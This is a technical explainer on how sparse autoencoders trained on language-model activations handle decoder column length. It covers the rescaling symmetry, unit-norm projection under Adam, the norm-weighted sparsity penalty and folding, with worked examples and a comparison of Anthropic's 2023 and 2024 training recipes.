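# Decoder norm constraints and norm-weighted sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

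## Why the length of a decoder vector matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one vector for each number in the list, multiplies each vector by its number, and adds the results to rebuild the original activation. The usual way of keeping the list sparse stops working if the decoder vectors can grow without limit, so every SAE trained this way needs a rule about their length.

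Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are needed because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, which works because only a few concepts are present on any one input. If this is roughly right, we should look for a large set of directions, more numerous than the neurons, of which a handful account for each activation vector. Bricken and colleagues searched for them in a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse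 autoencoders* (2024) includes an SAE with 16 million directions, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector. Each hidden unit of the SAE is a *latent*. (The word "feature" is better kept for the concept that one hopes a latent tracks, since the two need not coincide.) Latent i has an encoder row w_i, an encoder bias b_i and a *decoder column* d_i, which is a vector of the same size as x. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the latent's activation is

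f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i)

and the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m.

ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so activations are never negative and most latents add nothing to a given reconstruction. The vector b_dec is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Latent i adds the vector f_i d_i to the reconstruction. The length of this vector is f_i‖d_i‖, the activation times the Euclidean length of the decoder column. This product is the latent's *contribution*.

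Training minimises, on average over the data, the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the *plain L1 penalty*. The coefficient λ weights the penalty relative to the error, so a higher λ should give sparser activity and a less accurate reconstruction.

Researchers would ideally train an SAE to keep *L0* low. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and it is the standard measure of how sparse an SAE is. But *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that L0 cannot be optimised directly because it is not differentiable. Reducing an activation from 2 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged, so L0 gives no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty, which sums the activations, does give a gradient and is used instead. Unlike L0, it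 depends on the size of each activation, so a latent active at 0.02 adds only a hundredth as much to the L1 penalty as a latent active at 2, although both add the same amount to L0.

A *dead latent* is one that has not fired over some long run of inputs, so it takes up space in the SAE without contributing to its output. The length of the run is a convention. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 100 million inputs, while Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used 10 million. A latent for a very rare concept could count as dead under the 10-million standard but not under the 100-million one, which can affect comparisons of dead-latent counts.

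### The rescaling symmetry

If we multiply one latent's encoder row and encoder bias by a positive number c and divide its decoder column by c, the reconstruction stays the same for every input.

The proof needs only one property of ReLU, which is that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is above 0. If z is positive, both sides equal cz; if z is zero or negative, both sides are zero. The new activation of the latent is therefore

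ReLU(c w_i · (x − b_dec) + c b_i) = c f_i,

and the decoder multiplies it by the new column d_i/c, which gives (c f_i)(d_i/c) = f_i d_i, exactly as before. Since c f_i is positive on the same inputs as f_i, the latent also fires on the same inputs, and L0 stays put. (A negative c would not do: it would flip the sign of the encoder's output and change which inputs make the latent fire.)

Each latent has its own c, so an SAE with 131,072 latents has 131,072 scale factors that can be chosen independently without changing the reconstruction. This argument is older than SAEs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, takes it from earlier work on dictionary learning, where there is no encoder and the activations are free variables, and notes that it still holds with an encoder because of this same property of ReLU.

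Rescaling changes the loss even though it leaves the reconstruction error the same. The latent's share of the penalty goes from λf_i to λc f_i, and c can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose a latent fires at f = 2 and its decoder column has length 1. Its contribution to the reconstruction has length 2, and it adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. Multiplying the activation by c = 0.01 and dividing the column by c gives an activation of 0.02 and a column of length 100, so the contribution still has length 0.02 × 100 = 2. The reconstruction and the number of active latents are unchanged, but the penalty falls to 0.02λ. Rescaling again with the same c reduces it to 0.0002λ, with a column of length 10,000. The penalty can get arbitrarily close to zero but can't reach it, because at c = 0 the latent would stop firing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they constrain the decoder because this rescaling can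 shrink the penalty without making anything sparser.

If every latent is rescaled in this way, the penalty shrinks toward zero, leaving only the reconstruction error. The lowest value the loss can approach is then the same for λ = 0.1 as for λ = 100, and the solution need not be sparse. For example, an SAE with twice as many latents as x has entries can copy its input perfectly by assigning two latents to each entry, one that fires when the entry is positive and one that fires when it is negative. Half of those latents are active on a typical input, which makes them useless for interpretation. Yet with short enough encoder rows and correspondingly long decoder columns, this SAE has zero reconstruction error and a penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

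Under a plain L1 penalty, gradient descent drifts toward smaller activations and longer decoder columns from the first step. The decoder column does not appear in the penalty, so the penalty's gradient acts only on the encoder and pushes the activation down. The reconstruction then falls short, and the gradient of the error term corrects this partly through the encoder and partly by lengthening the decoder column. In the limit of very small steps, the quantity ‖w_i‖² + b_i² − ‖d_i‖² stays constant if training minimises the reconstruction error alone. With the penalty added, it falls at a rate of 2λ times the latent's mean activation, so length keeps shifting from the encoder to the decoder as long as the latent fires.

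The drift slows as activations shrink, so a run of finite length would probably exploit the loophole only in part. That is hardly better. The effective strength of the penalty would then depend on the learning rate and on when training happened to stop. (SAE training normally uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps, and the exact rule above does not hold for it, though the penalty's gradient still acts on the encoder alone.)

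A latent's activation f_i equals the size of its contribution to the reconstruction divided by ‖d_i‖, so the plain L1 penalty is λ/‖d_i‖ per unit of contribution. A latent whose decoder column has length 10 therefore incurs a tenth of the penalty of one whose column has length 1, for the same effect on the reconstruction. When column lengths can vary, λ has no definite meaning, and neither does the size of an activation, since 2 and 0.02 may describe the same contribution. The L1 penalty is meaningful only if the column lengths are fixed or included in the penalty.

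### Precedents in sparse coding

This was already known when researchers began to train SAEs on language models. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, is the same problem without the neural network. Given many data vectors, the goal is to find a set of dictionary vectors such that a sparse weighted sum of them approximates each data vector. The dictionary vectors correspond to the SAE's decoder columns and the weights to its activations.

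Hoyer's *Non-negative sparse coding* explains the problem perhaps most clearly. Scaling the dictionary up and the weights down always lowers the objective, so joint optimisation makes the dictionary entries grow without bound while the weights tend to zero. More importantly, in Hoyer's view, the solution no longer depends on the sparsity term. The problem comes from the sparsity penalty, since, as Hoyer also observes, plain non-negative matrix factorisation fits the data in the same way without a penalty and needs no constraint on scale.

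Only the product of the weights and the dictionary vectors affects the fit, so the scale of either can be fixed. Hoyer reports that Olshausen and Field, in their sparse coding of natural images, kept the variance of each weight at one, while Harpur fixed the lengths of the dictionary vectors. Hoyer's own method follows Harpur. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* instead sets the norm of each row of weights to one, purely for convenience.

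It became common practice to limit each dictionary vector to a length of at most one, as *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) records. According to *Dictionary Identification* (2009), the optimum under this limit is reached when the length is exactly one. If a vector in use were shorter, one could lengthen it and shrink its weights to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The choice of one as the limit is arbitrary, because changing it is equivalent to changing λ. A limit is still needed if one caps the reconstruction error at a tolerance and minimises only the size of the weights, since dictionary vectors of arbitrary length make that task trivial too, according to *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019).

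Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty have the same problem. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, added a penalty that pushes hidden units towards the flat parts of their activation function. For a ReLU-type unit, the flat part is where the output is zero, and the penalty reduces to an L1 penalty on activations. They therefore expected what they call the "scale ambiguity" of L1 regularisation, and avoided it by rescaling the decoder vectors to length one after every ten training updates.

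The direction of the scaling depends on what the penalty rewards. The same paper has a small example in which the scale moved in the opposite direction. The activation function was flat at both ends and sloped in the middle, and the weights were unconstrained. Training scaled the encoder up, which narrowed the sloped region and moved more inputs onto the flat parts.

For their image experiments with that activation function, Goroshin and LeCun tied the weights, making the decoder the transpose of the encoder. Tying removes the scaling symmetry, because multiplying a latent's encoder and decoder vectors by c multiplies its contribution by c², and the reconstruction suffers. This would also work for SAEs, but Bricken and colleagues rejected it for a different reason. In their trained SAEs, latents with similar decoder columns had encoder rows that pointed further apart, which reduced crosstalk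 between the latents, and tied weights would prevent that. In a replication published alongside their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The encoder and decoder seem to serve different functions, but allowing them to differ leaves their relative scale undetermined.

A later study suggests that unconstrained lengths can also leave many decoder vectors looking like noise. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (Jiang and de la Iglesia, 2021) examines a probabilistic relative of the SAE, in which the encoder outputs a distribution over activations and a prior that favours values near zero replaces the L1 penalty. The original model had dropped the older rule that decoder vectors have length one. After training on patches of natural images,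 296 of its 450 decoder vectors looked like noise, and 154 resembled the oriented edge detectors that sparse coding normally finds. With the rule restored, 76 looked like noise and 374 resembled edge detectors. The mean squared reconstruction error on held-out patches also fell slightly, from 0.00875 to 0.00769.

Jiang and de la Iglesia conclude that the unit-norm constraint is critical for learning good filters. The result deserves some caution as evidence about SAEs because it comes from a course project on small images, and the improved training recipe also included a more expressive encoder and a lower weight on the prior. The useless vectors were extremely short, and the suspected cause was that a few vectors received most of the gradient while the rest barely trained. This looks more like an early form of the dead-latent problem than the failure described above, in which columns grow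 to reduce a penalty.

Anthropic has published two remedies for SAEs on language models. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues kept every decoder column at length one throughout training. In April 2024, Anthropic instead let the columns take any length and multiplied each activation in the sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder column.

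## Holding decoder columns at length one by projection

If every decoder column has length one, a latent's activation equals the size of its contribution, so training can lower the plain L1 penalty only by making the latents contribute less. But nearly every gradient descent update changes a column's length as well as its direction, so the training procedure has to correct the length repeatedly.

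The obvious correction is to divide each column by its length after every update. Bricken and colleagues started with this, then found a version that did slightly better. The difference comes from Adam, the optimiser they used.

### Adam's two running averages

The gradient of the loss with respect to a decoder column is a vector with one coordinate for each entry of the column. It points in the direction where a small change to the column raises the loss fastest. Plain gradient descent changes the column by −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate, so a coordinate whose gradient is a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less.

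Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, evened this out by keeping two running averages for every parameter. If g is the parameter's latest gradient, each training step updates the averages as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The first average, m, follows the gradient itself and gives the optimiser momentum, since it still contains gradients from earlier steps. The second, v, follows the squared gradient and so measures how large the gradient typically is. Adam then changes the parameter by

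−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand.

Multiplying all the gradients by a constant does not change the step, because the constant cancels between m̂ and √v̂. Kingma and Ba show that a parameter usually moves by at most about η per step, however large its gradient. On the very first step the correction makes m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g², so each coordinate moves by almost exactly η, downwards if its gradient is positive and upwards if it is negative. (A coordinate with zero gradient stays put.)

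Adam rescales each coordinate of a decoder column separately, so its step can point in a different direction from the gradient. The column's length, however, depends on all of its coordinates together.

### The procedure

Take a column d of length one and its gradient g. The part of g that is parallel to d is (g · d)d, and a step along it only makes the column longer or shorter. The remainder, g − (g · d)d, is perpendicular to d, and a small step along it turns the column while leaving its length almost unchanged. These are the *radial* and *tangential* parts of the gradient. The procedure uses them as follows, for every column at every training step:

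1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on the current batch.
2. Replace g with its tangential part, g − (g · d)d.
3. Give the result to Adam, which updates m and v and moves the column.
4. Divide the column by its length, which brings it back to one.

The encoder rows and the biases have no such constraint and receive ordinary Adam updates.

Bricken and colleagues' first implementation reset the column lengths without removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column. They explain that the reset then discards any change in length from the gradient step, so the gradient that Adam uses differs from the true one. Removing the parallel part beforehand gave "a small but real reduction in total loss", but they do not report its size. They offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for each of their changes to the standard autoencoder instead of rigorous ablations, because they made the changes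 at different times and the changes can interact.

Bricken and colleagues describe removing the parallel part of the gradient "instead" of resetting the column lengths, so it is unclear whether they also reset them after each step. Later implementations do both. AI Safety Foundation's library documentation, *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, explains that the reset is still needed after each step because Adam's momentum can change a column's length even when the parallel part of the gradient has been removed. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, also combines the two and cites Bricken and colleagues for the projection. Its training runs renormalise the columns after every update even though they set β₁ to zero, which turns momentum off, so momentum can't be the only reason for the reset.

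With plain gradient descent the second step would hardly matter. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive what happens when one takes an ordinary gradient step and then normalises the column. To first order in η, the result is

d − η(g − (g · d)d).

A projected gradient step would take the column to nearly the same place. Removing the radial part before the step or after it gives results that differ only by terms of order η², which are negligible at the small learning rates used in SAE training, so any larger difference has to come from Adam.

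### A worked example in two dimensions

This example is derived from Adam's update rule, not taken from an experiment. Let the column be d = (0.8, 0.6), which has length one, and let the gradient be g = (1, 0). The dot product g · d is 0.8, so the radial part of the gradient is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48). Subtracting it leaves the projected gradient (0.36, −0.48).

In two dimensions a column can turn in only two directions, and here turning along the tangent (−0.6, 0.8) lowers the loss. The table splits the first step of each method into movement along this tangent and change in length.

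| Optimiser and gradient | First step | Movement along the tangent | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent, raw gradient | (−η, 0) | 0.6η | −0.8η |
| Plain descent, projected gradient | (−0.36η, 0.48η) | 0.6η | 0 |
| Adam, raw gradient | (−η, 0) | 0.6η | −0.8η |
| Adam, projected gradient | (−η, η) | 1.4η | −0.2η |

Plain descent turns the column by the same amount with the raw gradient as with the projected one, as Costa and Tolooshams' result implies. Adam turns it more than twice as far with the projected gradient. The raw gradient is zero in the second coordinate, so Adam does not change that coordinate, although turning the column properly requires increasing it. The projected gradient is nonzero there, so Adam moves the coordinate by a full η.

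The projected step still changes the column's length. The projected gradient (0.36, −0.48) is perpendicular to d, but Adam replaces it with its signs, (1, −1), which are not perpendicular to d. The step therefore has a radial part of 0.2η, which shortens the column. This happens on the first step, before any momentum has built up, which is why Gemma Scope's runs need the reset as well. With η = 0.01, far larger than anyone would use for an SAE, the column's length after the step is 0.992 with the raw gradient and 0.998 with the projected gradient. After the reset, the columns are about (0.796, 0.605) and (0.792, 0.611), respectively.

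Whether training converges to the right point matters more than taking longer steps, since one could also lengthen the steps by raising the learning rate. The same two-dimensional column can show where training converges too.

Suppose the encoder is optimal under the plain L1 penalty and the column d already points in the best direction. The column's gradient is still nonzero. Scaling up the latent's encoder row and bias would reduce the reconstruction error but raise the penalty, and at the optimum the two effects cancel. Scaling up the column would reduce the error by just as much without raising the penalty. The gradient with respect to the column is therefore −λ times the latent's mean activation times d. This gradient is entirely radial, and descent along it would lengthen the column. The constraint blocks this loophole but does not remove the radial component from the gradient.

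Let that gradient be −0.5d, or (−0.4, −0.3). The projected gradient is zero, so Adam leaves the column unchanged once its moving averages reflect this. With the raw gradient, Adam's first step is (η, η), which lengthens the column by 1.4η and turns it by 0.2η. The reset undoes the lengthening but not the turn, so Adam has moved the column away from the best direction even though the raw gradient was parallel to the column.

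In real training the gradient varies from batch to batch, and the size of the effect depends on v. If v were the same for every coordinate of the column, a radial gradient would give a radial step, and the reset would undo it completely. If v differs between coordinates, the column drifts until the pull from the reconstruction error balances the drift. A lower learning rate would slow the drift but would not move the point of balance. This is one way the discrepancy that Bricken and colleagues describe could raise the final loss. It fits with the improvement they saw, though they did not test this explanation. The radial direction is only one of the 512 dimensions of each column in their SAEs, which may partly explain why the improvement was small.

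Resampling, which reinitialises latents that have stopped firing, must also satisfy the constraint. Bricken and colleagues give each resampled latent a new column of length one and clear Adam's running averages for it.

### Trouble at large dictionary sizes

In its April 2024 update, Anthropic reported that the 2023 setup, when run with a large number of latents, often had higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents.

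That single sentence does not give the number of latents at which the trouble began, how many latents died or how similar the near-duplicates were. It joins the three problems with "or", so they may not have appeared in the same runs. The team also asks readers to treat the update like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Still, this is a first-hand report from the team that designed the setup, and there is little reason to doubt the observation.

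The cause is another matter. It would be natural to blame the length constraint, because Anthropic replaced it with free column lengths and a norm-weighted penalty and believed this to be the most important change. But many other things changed too. Among them:

- The encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, and the decoder columns started with a fixed length, usually about 0.1.
- The weight λ of the penalty rose from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training.
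- The learning rate fell to zero over the last 20%.
- Training scaled the data to a standard size and limited the size of the gradient.
- The encoder no longer subtracted the decoder bias from its input.

Any of these could affect how many latents stay active or how low the loss gets. Bricken and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate during training and saw no further gain, but it might still help at larger sizes or alongside the other changes. Anthropic says it had not ablated every decision.

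No published experiment traces any of the three problems to the projection. The drift in the worked example is unlikely to explain them, because it arises when one resets the columns without projecting the gradient, and the 2023 setup already included the projection. The constraint itself could still contribute, for instance because it prevents a latent from fading in or out by changing the length of its column. Testing this would require pairs of runs at several dictionary sizes. The runs in each pair would share the same initialisation, data scaling and schedules, and differ only in the rule for column length and the matching penalty.

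Some evidence also suggests that columns of length one are compatible with very large dictionaries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, whose largest SAE has 16 million latents, normalises the decoder and projects away the parallel part of the gradient for the same reason as Bricken and colleagues. This is evidence against the idea that fixing the lengths is enough to make a large dictionary fail. It does not show that the 2023 setup would have worked at that size, because these SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest activations and have their own measures against dead latents.

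### The constraint in current work

Researchers have continued to use the constraint since Anthropic stopped. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting weights to see which latents reappear. Their main experiment used 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on activations from the language model GPT-2. Their comparisons included SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

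Their procedure computes the length-one version of each column, removes the part of the gradient parallel to it, and replaces the stored column with the normalised one. They list all three operations as preparation for the gradient step, so the reset seems to come just before Adam's step, not just after it. Over a long run this makes almost no difference, because a reset before one step is also a reset after the previous step, but the columns can be slightly off length one when training stops. Gerasimov and colleagues normalise the decoder once more at the end and scale the encoder weights and biases to compensate, which the rescaling symmetry allows without changing the output.

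Others use only part of the procedure. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studies networks that solve differential equations, using SAEs with 512 latents, ReLU and a plain L1 penalty. It describes resetting the decoder columns to length one after each Adam update but mentions no projection of the gradient, which matches Bricken and colleagues' first implementation. This seems to have worked well enough, in that none of the 54 SAEs had a dead latent, but the dictionaries are small and 15 to 28% of their latents are active on a typical input.

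*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) builds the constraint into the decoder. Its SAEs store columns of any length and divide each column by its length whenever they compute a reconstruction. The divisor has a small lower limit to avoid division by zero.

This design makes the separate projection unnecessary. Above the lower limit, changing the length of a stored column doesn't affect the output, so the gradient with respect to that column has no radial part. By the chain rule, it equals the tangential part of g divided by the stored length. The stored columns don't need to be reset either, but their lengths can now drift. A step of a given size turns a long column less than a short one, so the effective learning rate for a column's direction depends on its stored length.

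An SAE doesn't need unit-length decoder columns if something else fixes the scale. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines a family of SAEs whose activations are confined to values between 0 and 1, with a separate operation that restores the length of the output. It reports that in short training runs on 5 million tokens, length constraints on the encoder and decoder had no practical effect as long as that operation was active. This result has little bearing on SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, because their activations carry the scale.

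The main argument for columns of length one is that they make activations easy to interpret. Patil and colleagues argue that the activation then carries all the information about scale, so a larger activation unambiguously means more of that latent's direction is present. Within one SAE, a latent active at 3 adds a vector 1.5 times as long as a latent active at 2. The constraint also simplifies interventions. Patil and colleagues test what a latent does by subtracting a multiple of f_i d_i from the network's hidden state, and with columns of length one they can get the size of that change directly from the activation.

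The comparison holds only in the space where the SAE was trained. Patil and colleagues first rescale every coordinate of the hidden state to have a standard deviation of one, and say the constraint is meaningful only when the inputs are roughly standardised. Converting back to the original units can give two columns of equal length different lengths, because some coordinates stretch more than others. Comparisons between SAEs need even more care. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that lists unit-norm decoders as one answer to the scale ambiguity, cautions that a coefficient of one in two different dictionaries need not be an equal intervention. It recommends recording how each study normalised its inputs and how it converted intervention strength into the model's activation space. Even in a single SAE, contributions of equal length can have very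 different effects on what the model does next.

Readable activations are also a reason to want columns of length one in the finished SAE, but not necessarily a reason to enforce that length at every training step. Gerasimov and colleagues' final normalisation would work just as well on columns whose length was unconstrained during training, provided that the training loss had some other way to prevent column growth from reducing the penalty.

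## Leaving the length free and charging for it in the penalty

The April 2024 scheme builds this protection into the loss. Anthropic lets each decoder column take any length and minimises, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖).

The second term, the *norm-weighted penalty*, adds up the sizes of the latents' contributions, whereas the plain L1 penalty adds up their activations.

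If we rescale a latent by c, its activation becomes c f_i and its column's length becomes ‖d_i‖/c, so the product f_i‖d_i‖ stays the same. The rescaling that cut the plain penalty from 2λ to 0.02λ in the earlier example leaves the norm-weighted penalty at 2λ. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match therefore doesn't lower the loss, so we don't need to project or reset the columns.

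### Folding

At the end of training the columns have different lengths, which makes the activations awkward to read. Anthropic's answer is to rewrite the finished SAE so that every column has length one. For each latent, the new encoder row, encoder bias and decoder column are

w_i′ = ‖d_i‖ w_i

b_i′ = ‖d_i‖ b_i

d_i′ = d_i / ‖d_i‖

and the decoder bias stays as it was. This rewriting is *folding*, and it is the rescaling symmetry with c set to the column's own length. A latent with a column of length 0.25, an encoder bias of −0.4 and an activation of 8 becomes a latent with a column of length 1, a bias of −0.1 and an activation of 2.

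The folded SAE has the same outputs and the same loss as the original. Suppose first that no column has length zero. Folding is then a case of the rescaling symmetry, so the reconstruction and its error stay the same on every input, and each new activation f_i′ equals ‖d_i‖f_i. The new columns have length one, so the folded SAE's norm-weighted penalty is the same as its plain L1 penalty, λ Σ f_i′. This equals λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖, which is the original SAE's penalty.

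We have to treat a column of length zero separately, because we can't divide by its length. Its latent adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so we can give it any column of length one and set its encoder row and bias to zero. The latent then never fires, so the outputs and loss stay the same.

### Why the two schemes have the same minima

Every SAE with free column lengths thus has a unit-norm equivalent with the same loss. Conversely, a unit-norm SAE is already a free-length SAE whose columns have length one, and the two penalties are equal for it. Both schemes can therefore reach the same losses. Each optimum under the unit-norm constraint corresponds to a family of optima under the norm-weighted penalty, which differ only in how each latent's scale is divided between encoder and decoder.

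Training may not find the global optimum, so it matters that local minima correspond too. If no decoder column has length zero, the free-length SAE is at a local minimum exactly when its unit-norm twin is. Undoing the folding turns a small change that lowers the twin's loss into a small change that lowers the free-length SAE's loss by the same amount, and folding does the same in the other direction.

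The norm-weighted penalty therefore can't produce better SAEs by having better optima. With the same λ, data and error term, any difference between the results must come from the training path or from something else in the training setup. The equivalence also means that the norm-weighted loss of one run can be compared directly with the plain L1 loss of the other.

The argument assumes that nothing else in the loss depends on the lengths, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, would break it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies penalties of this kind on encoder and decoder weights. Suppose we add α(‖w_i‖² + ‖d_i‖²) to the loss for each latent. If column lengths are free, the extra term is smallest, for a fixed product of the two lengths, when they are equal. It is then 2α‖w_i‖‖d_i‖, or 2α times the length of the folded encoder row.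 If the column has length one, the extra term is α times the *square* of that length, plus a constant, so the two schemes would have different optima. Anthropic's recipe uses no weight decay, so the equivalence holds there.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) claims that the freedom to rescale latents is one reason SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries. This freedom could reduce agreement only indirectly, by changing where training ends up, because the paper measures agreement by the cosine similarity between decoder columns. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two SAEs that differ only by rescaling agree perfectly. The paper's remedy, which keeps the dot product w_i · d_i at one for every latent, doesn't remove the freedom, because rescaling leaves this product unchanged.

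### How the penalty acts during training

The calculations below follow from the loss and the optimisers' update rules. They show that the two schemes train differently, but nobody appears to have tested whether these differences explain the results Anthropic reported.

On an input where latent i fires, the gradient of the norm-weighted penalty with respect to its decoder column is

λ f_i d_i / ‖d_i‖.

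This vector points along the column, so under plain gradient descent the penalty only shortens the column, and any change in its direction comes from the reconstruction error. The penalty also acts on the encoder, where its gradient is λ‖d_i‖x for the row and λ‖d_i‖ for the bias. With the plain L1 penalty, these gradients are λx and λ, and the column gets no gradient from the penalty.

Under the October 2023 scheme, a column that already pointed in the best direction still had a radial gradient of −λ times the latent's mean activation times d_i. Adam could turn this gradient into a sideways step, which made the projection useful. The norm-weighted penalty removes this difficulty by adding a radial gradient of the same size in the opposite direction. The two cancel at the optimum, so the column's gradient is zero in every coordinate and there is no gradient for Adam to distort. Brzozowski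 and Chung give a similar practical reason for using the norm-weighted penalty in their experiments. It works with an ordinary, unconstrained optimiser, whereas projecting the columns requires careful synchronisation with Adam.

With free lengths, something still has to determine how long each column becomes, since the loss doesn't. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the answer is the starting point. Write g_w, g_b and g_d for the gradients of the loss with respect to a latent's encoder row, encoder bias and decoder column. Rescaling by a factor slightly above one moves the row along w_i, the bias along b_i and the column along −d_i. The loss does not change, so

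w_i · g_w + b_i g_b − d_i · g_d = 0.

Under the norm-weighted penalty, gradient descent changes ‖w_i‖² + b_i² − ‖d_i‖² at a rate of −2 times the left-hand side. That rate is zero, so the quantity stays constant throughout training. With the plain penalty and no constraint, the quantity falls for as long as the latent fires, which is the drift towards long columns described earlier. The norm-weighted penalty stops this drift by shortening the column at the rate that balances its effect on the encoder.

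Anthropic starts each encoder row as a copy of the latent's decoder column and each bias at zero, so the conserved quantity starts at zero. Plain gradient descent with small steps would keep the combined vector of encoder row and bias exactly the same length as the decoder column. Larger steps would add a small error of order η² per step, where η is the learning rate.

Adam doesn't preserve this balance. For example, a latent might have a single encoder weight w = 2, no bias and a single decoder weight d = 0.5, and increasing the product wd might lower the loss. The gradient with respect to d is then four times as large as the gradient with respect to w, so plain gradient descent moves d four times as far, and w² and d² grow by the same amount to first order. Adam's first step moves both weights by the learning rate η, so w² grows by about 4η and d² by only about η. Two SAEs that compute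 the same function but divide the scale differently between encoder and decoder will therefore train differently. Their scales can also drift during training, even though rescaling doesn't change the loss.

### One starting function, two paths

A column's length affects how quickly it can turn. A step of length s perpendicular to a column of length ℓ turns it by about s/ℓ radians, so the same step turns a column of length 0.1 about ten times as far as one of length 1.

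For example, an SAE for a layer with 512 neurons might start with every decoder column and encoder row at length 0.1. With Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.00005, Adam's first step moves each coordinate by about 0.00005, so each vector of 512 coordinates moves a distance of about 0.0011. Folding this SAE before training starts gives a unit-norm SAE that computes exactly the same function, with columns of length 1 and encoder rows of length 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

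| Scheme | Starting column length | Largest turn of the column | Starting encoder row length | Largest turn of the encoder row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free lengths, norm-weighted penalty | 0.1 | 0.65° | 0.1 | 0.65° |
| Unit-norm constraint, plain L1 penalty | 1 | 0.065° | 0.01 | 6.5° |

Each angle is an upper limit, and a vector turns that far only if the step is perpendicular to it. The encoder row and decoder column can turn equally fast in the free-length SAE, but in its twin the row can turn about a hundred times as fast as the column. The two SAEs have the same data, loss, starting function and optimiser, but they differ after one step.

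This also means that giving the two schemes the same learning rate doesn't make them match. A higher rate for the decoder and a lower one for the encoder would bring the twin's first step closer to that of the free-length SAE. But the match would not last, because free columns change length during training, which changes how far a given step turns them. Under the unit-norm constraint, how far a step turns a column depends only on the learning rate and the gradient.

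Free lengths also affect how quickly a latent's contribution grows or shrinks. A latent with one encoder weight w and one decoder weight d contributes p = wd per unit of input. If the decoder weight is fixed at 1, plain gradient descent changes p at a rate equal to the slope of the loss. If both weights are free and equal, the rate is 2p times the slope, so small contributions grow and shrink slowly under the norm-weighted scheme. At p = 0.01, the free latent changes at a fiftieth of the speed of the constrained one, and above p = 0.5 it changes faster than the constrained one.

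Adam narrows this gap. At p = 0.01, with both free weights at 0.1, a step of η in each changes p by about 0.2η, compared with η for the constrained latent, so the ratio is one to five instead of one to fifty. It is hard to tell from this which scheme should train better, because slow changes could give a weak latent time to find a useful direction or could just delay its learning. This may well depend on the starting lengths and the schedule for λ, both of which Anthropic changed along with the penalty.

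### The rest of the April 2024 recipe

The table compares the April 2024 recipe with the one Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023. Here, n is the number of entries in an activation vector.

| Setting | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | Length one, with projected gradients | Any length |
| Sparsity penalty | Plain L1 | Norm-weighted |
| Squared error | Averaged over the n entries | Summed over the n entries |
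| Encoder input | x minus the decoder bias | x |
| Decoder bias at the start | Geometric median of the data | Zero |
| Encoder at the start | PyTorch's default random weights | Transpose of the decoder |
| Column length at the start | One | 0.05 to 1, with 0.1 as the suggested value |
| Data scaling | None described | Average vector length of √n |
| λ during training | No warm-up described | Rises from zero over the first 5% of steps, usually to 5 |
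| Learning rate | No decay | Usually 0.00005, falling to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| Gradient clipping | None described | Total gradient length of at most 1 |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
| Resampling of dead latents | Four times during training | None |

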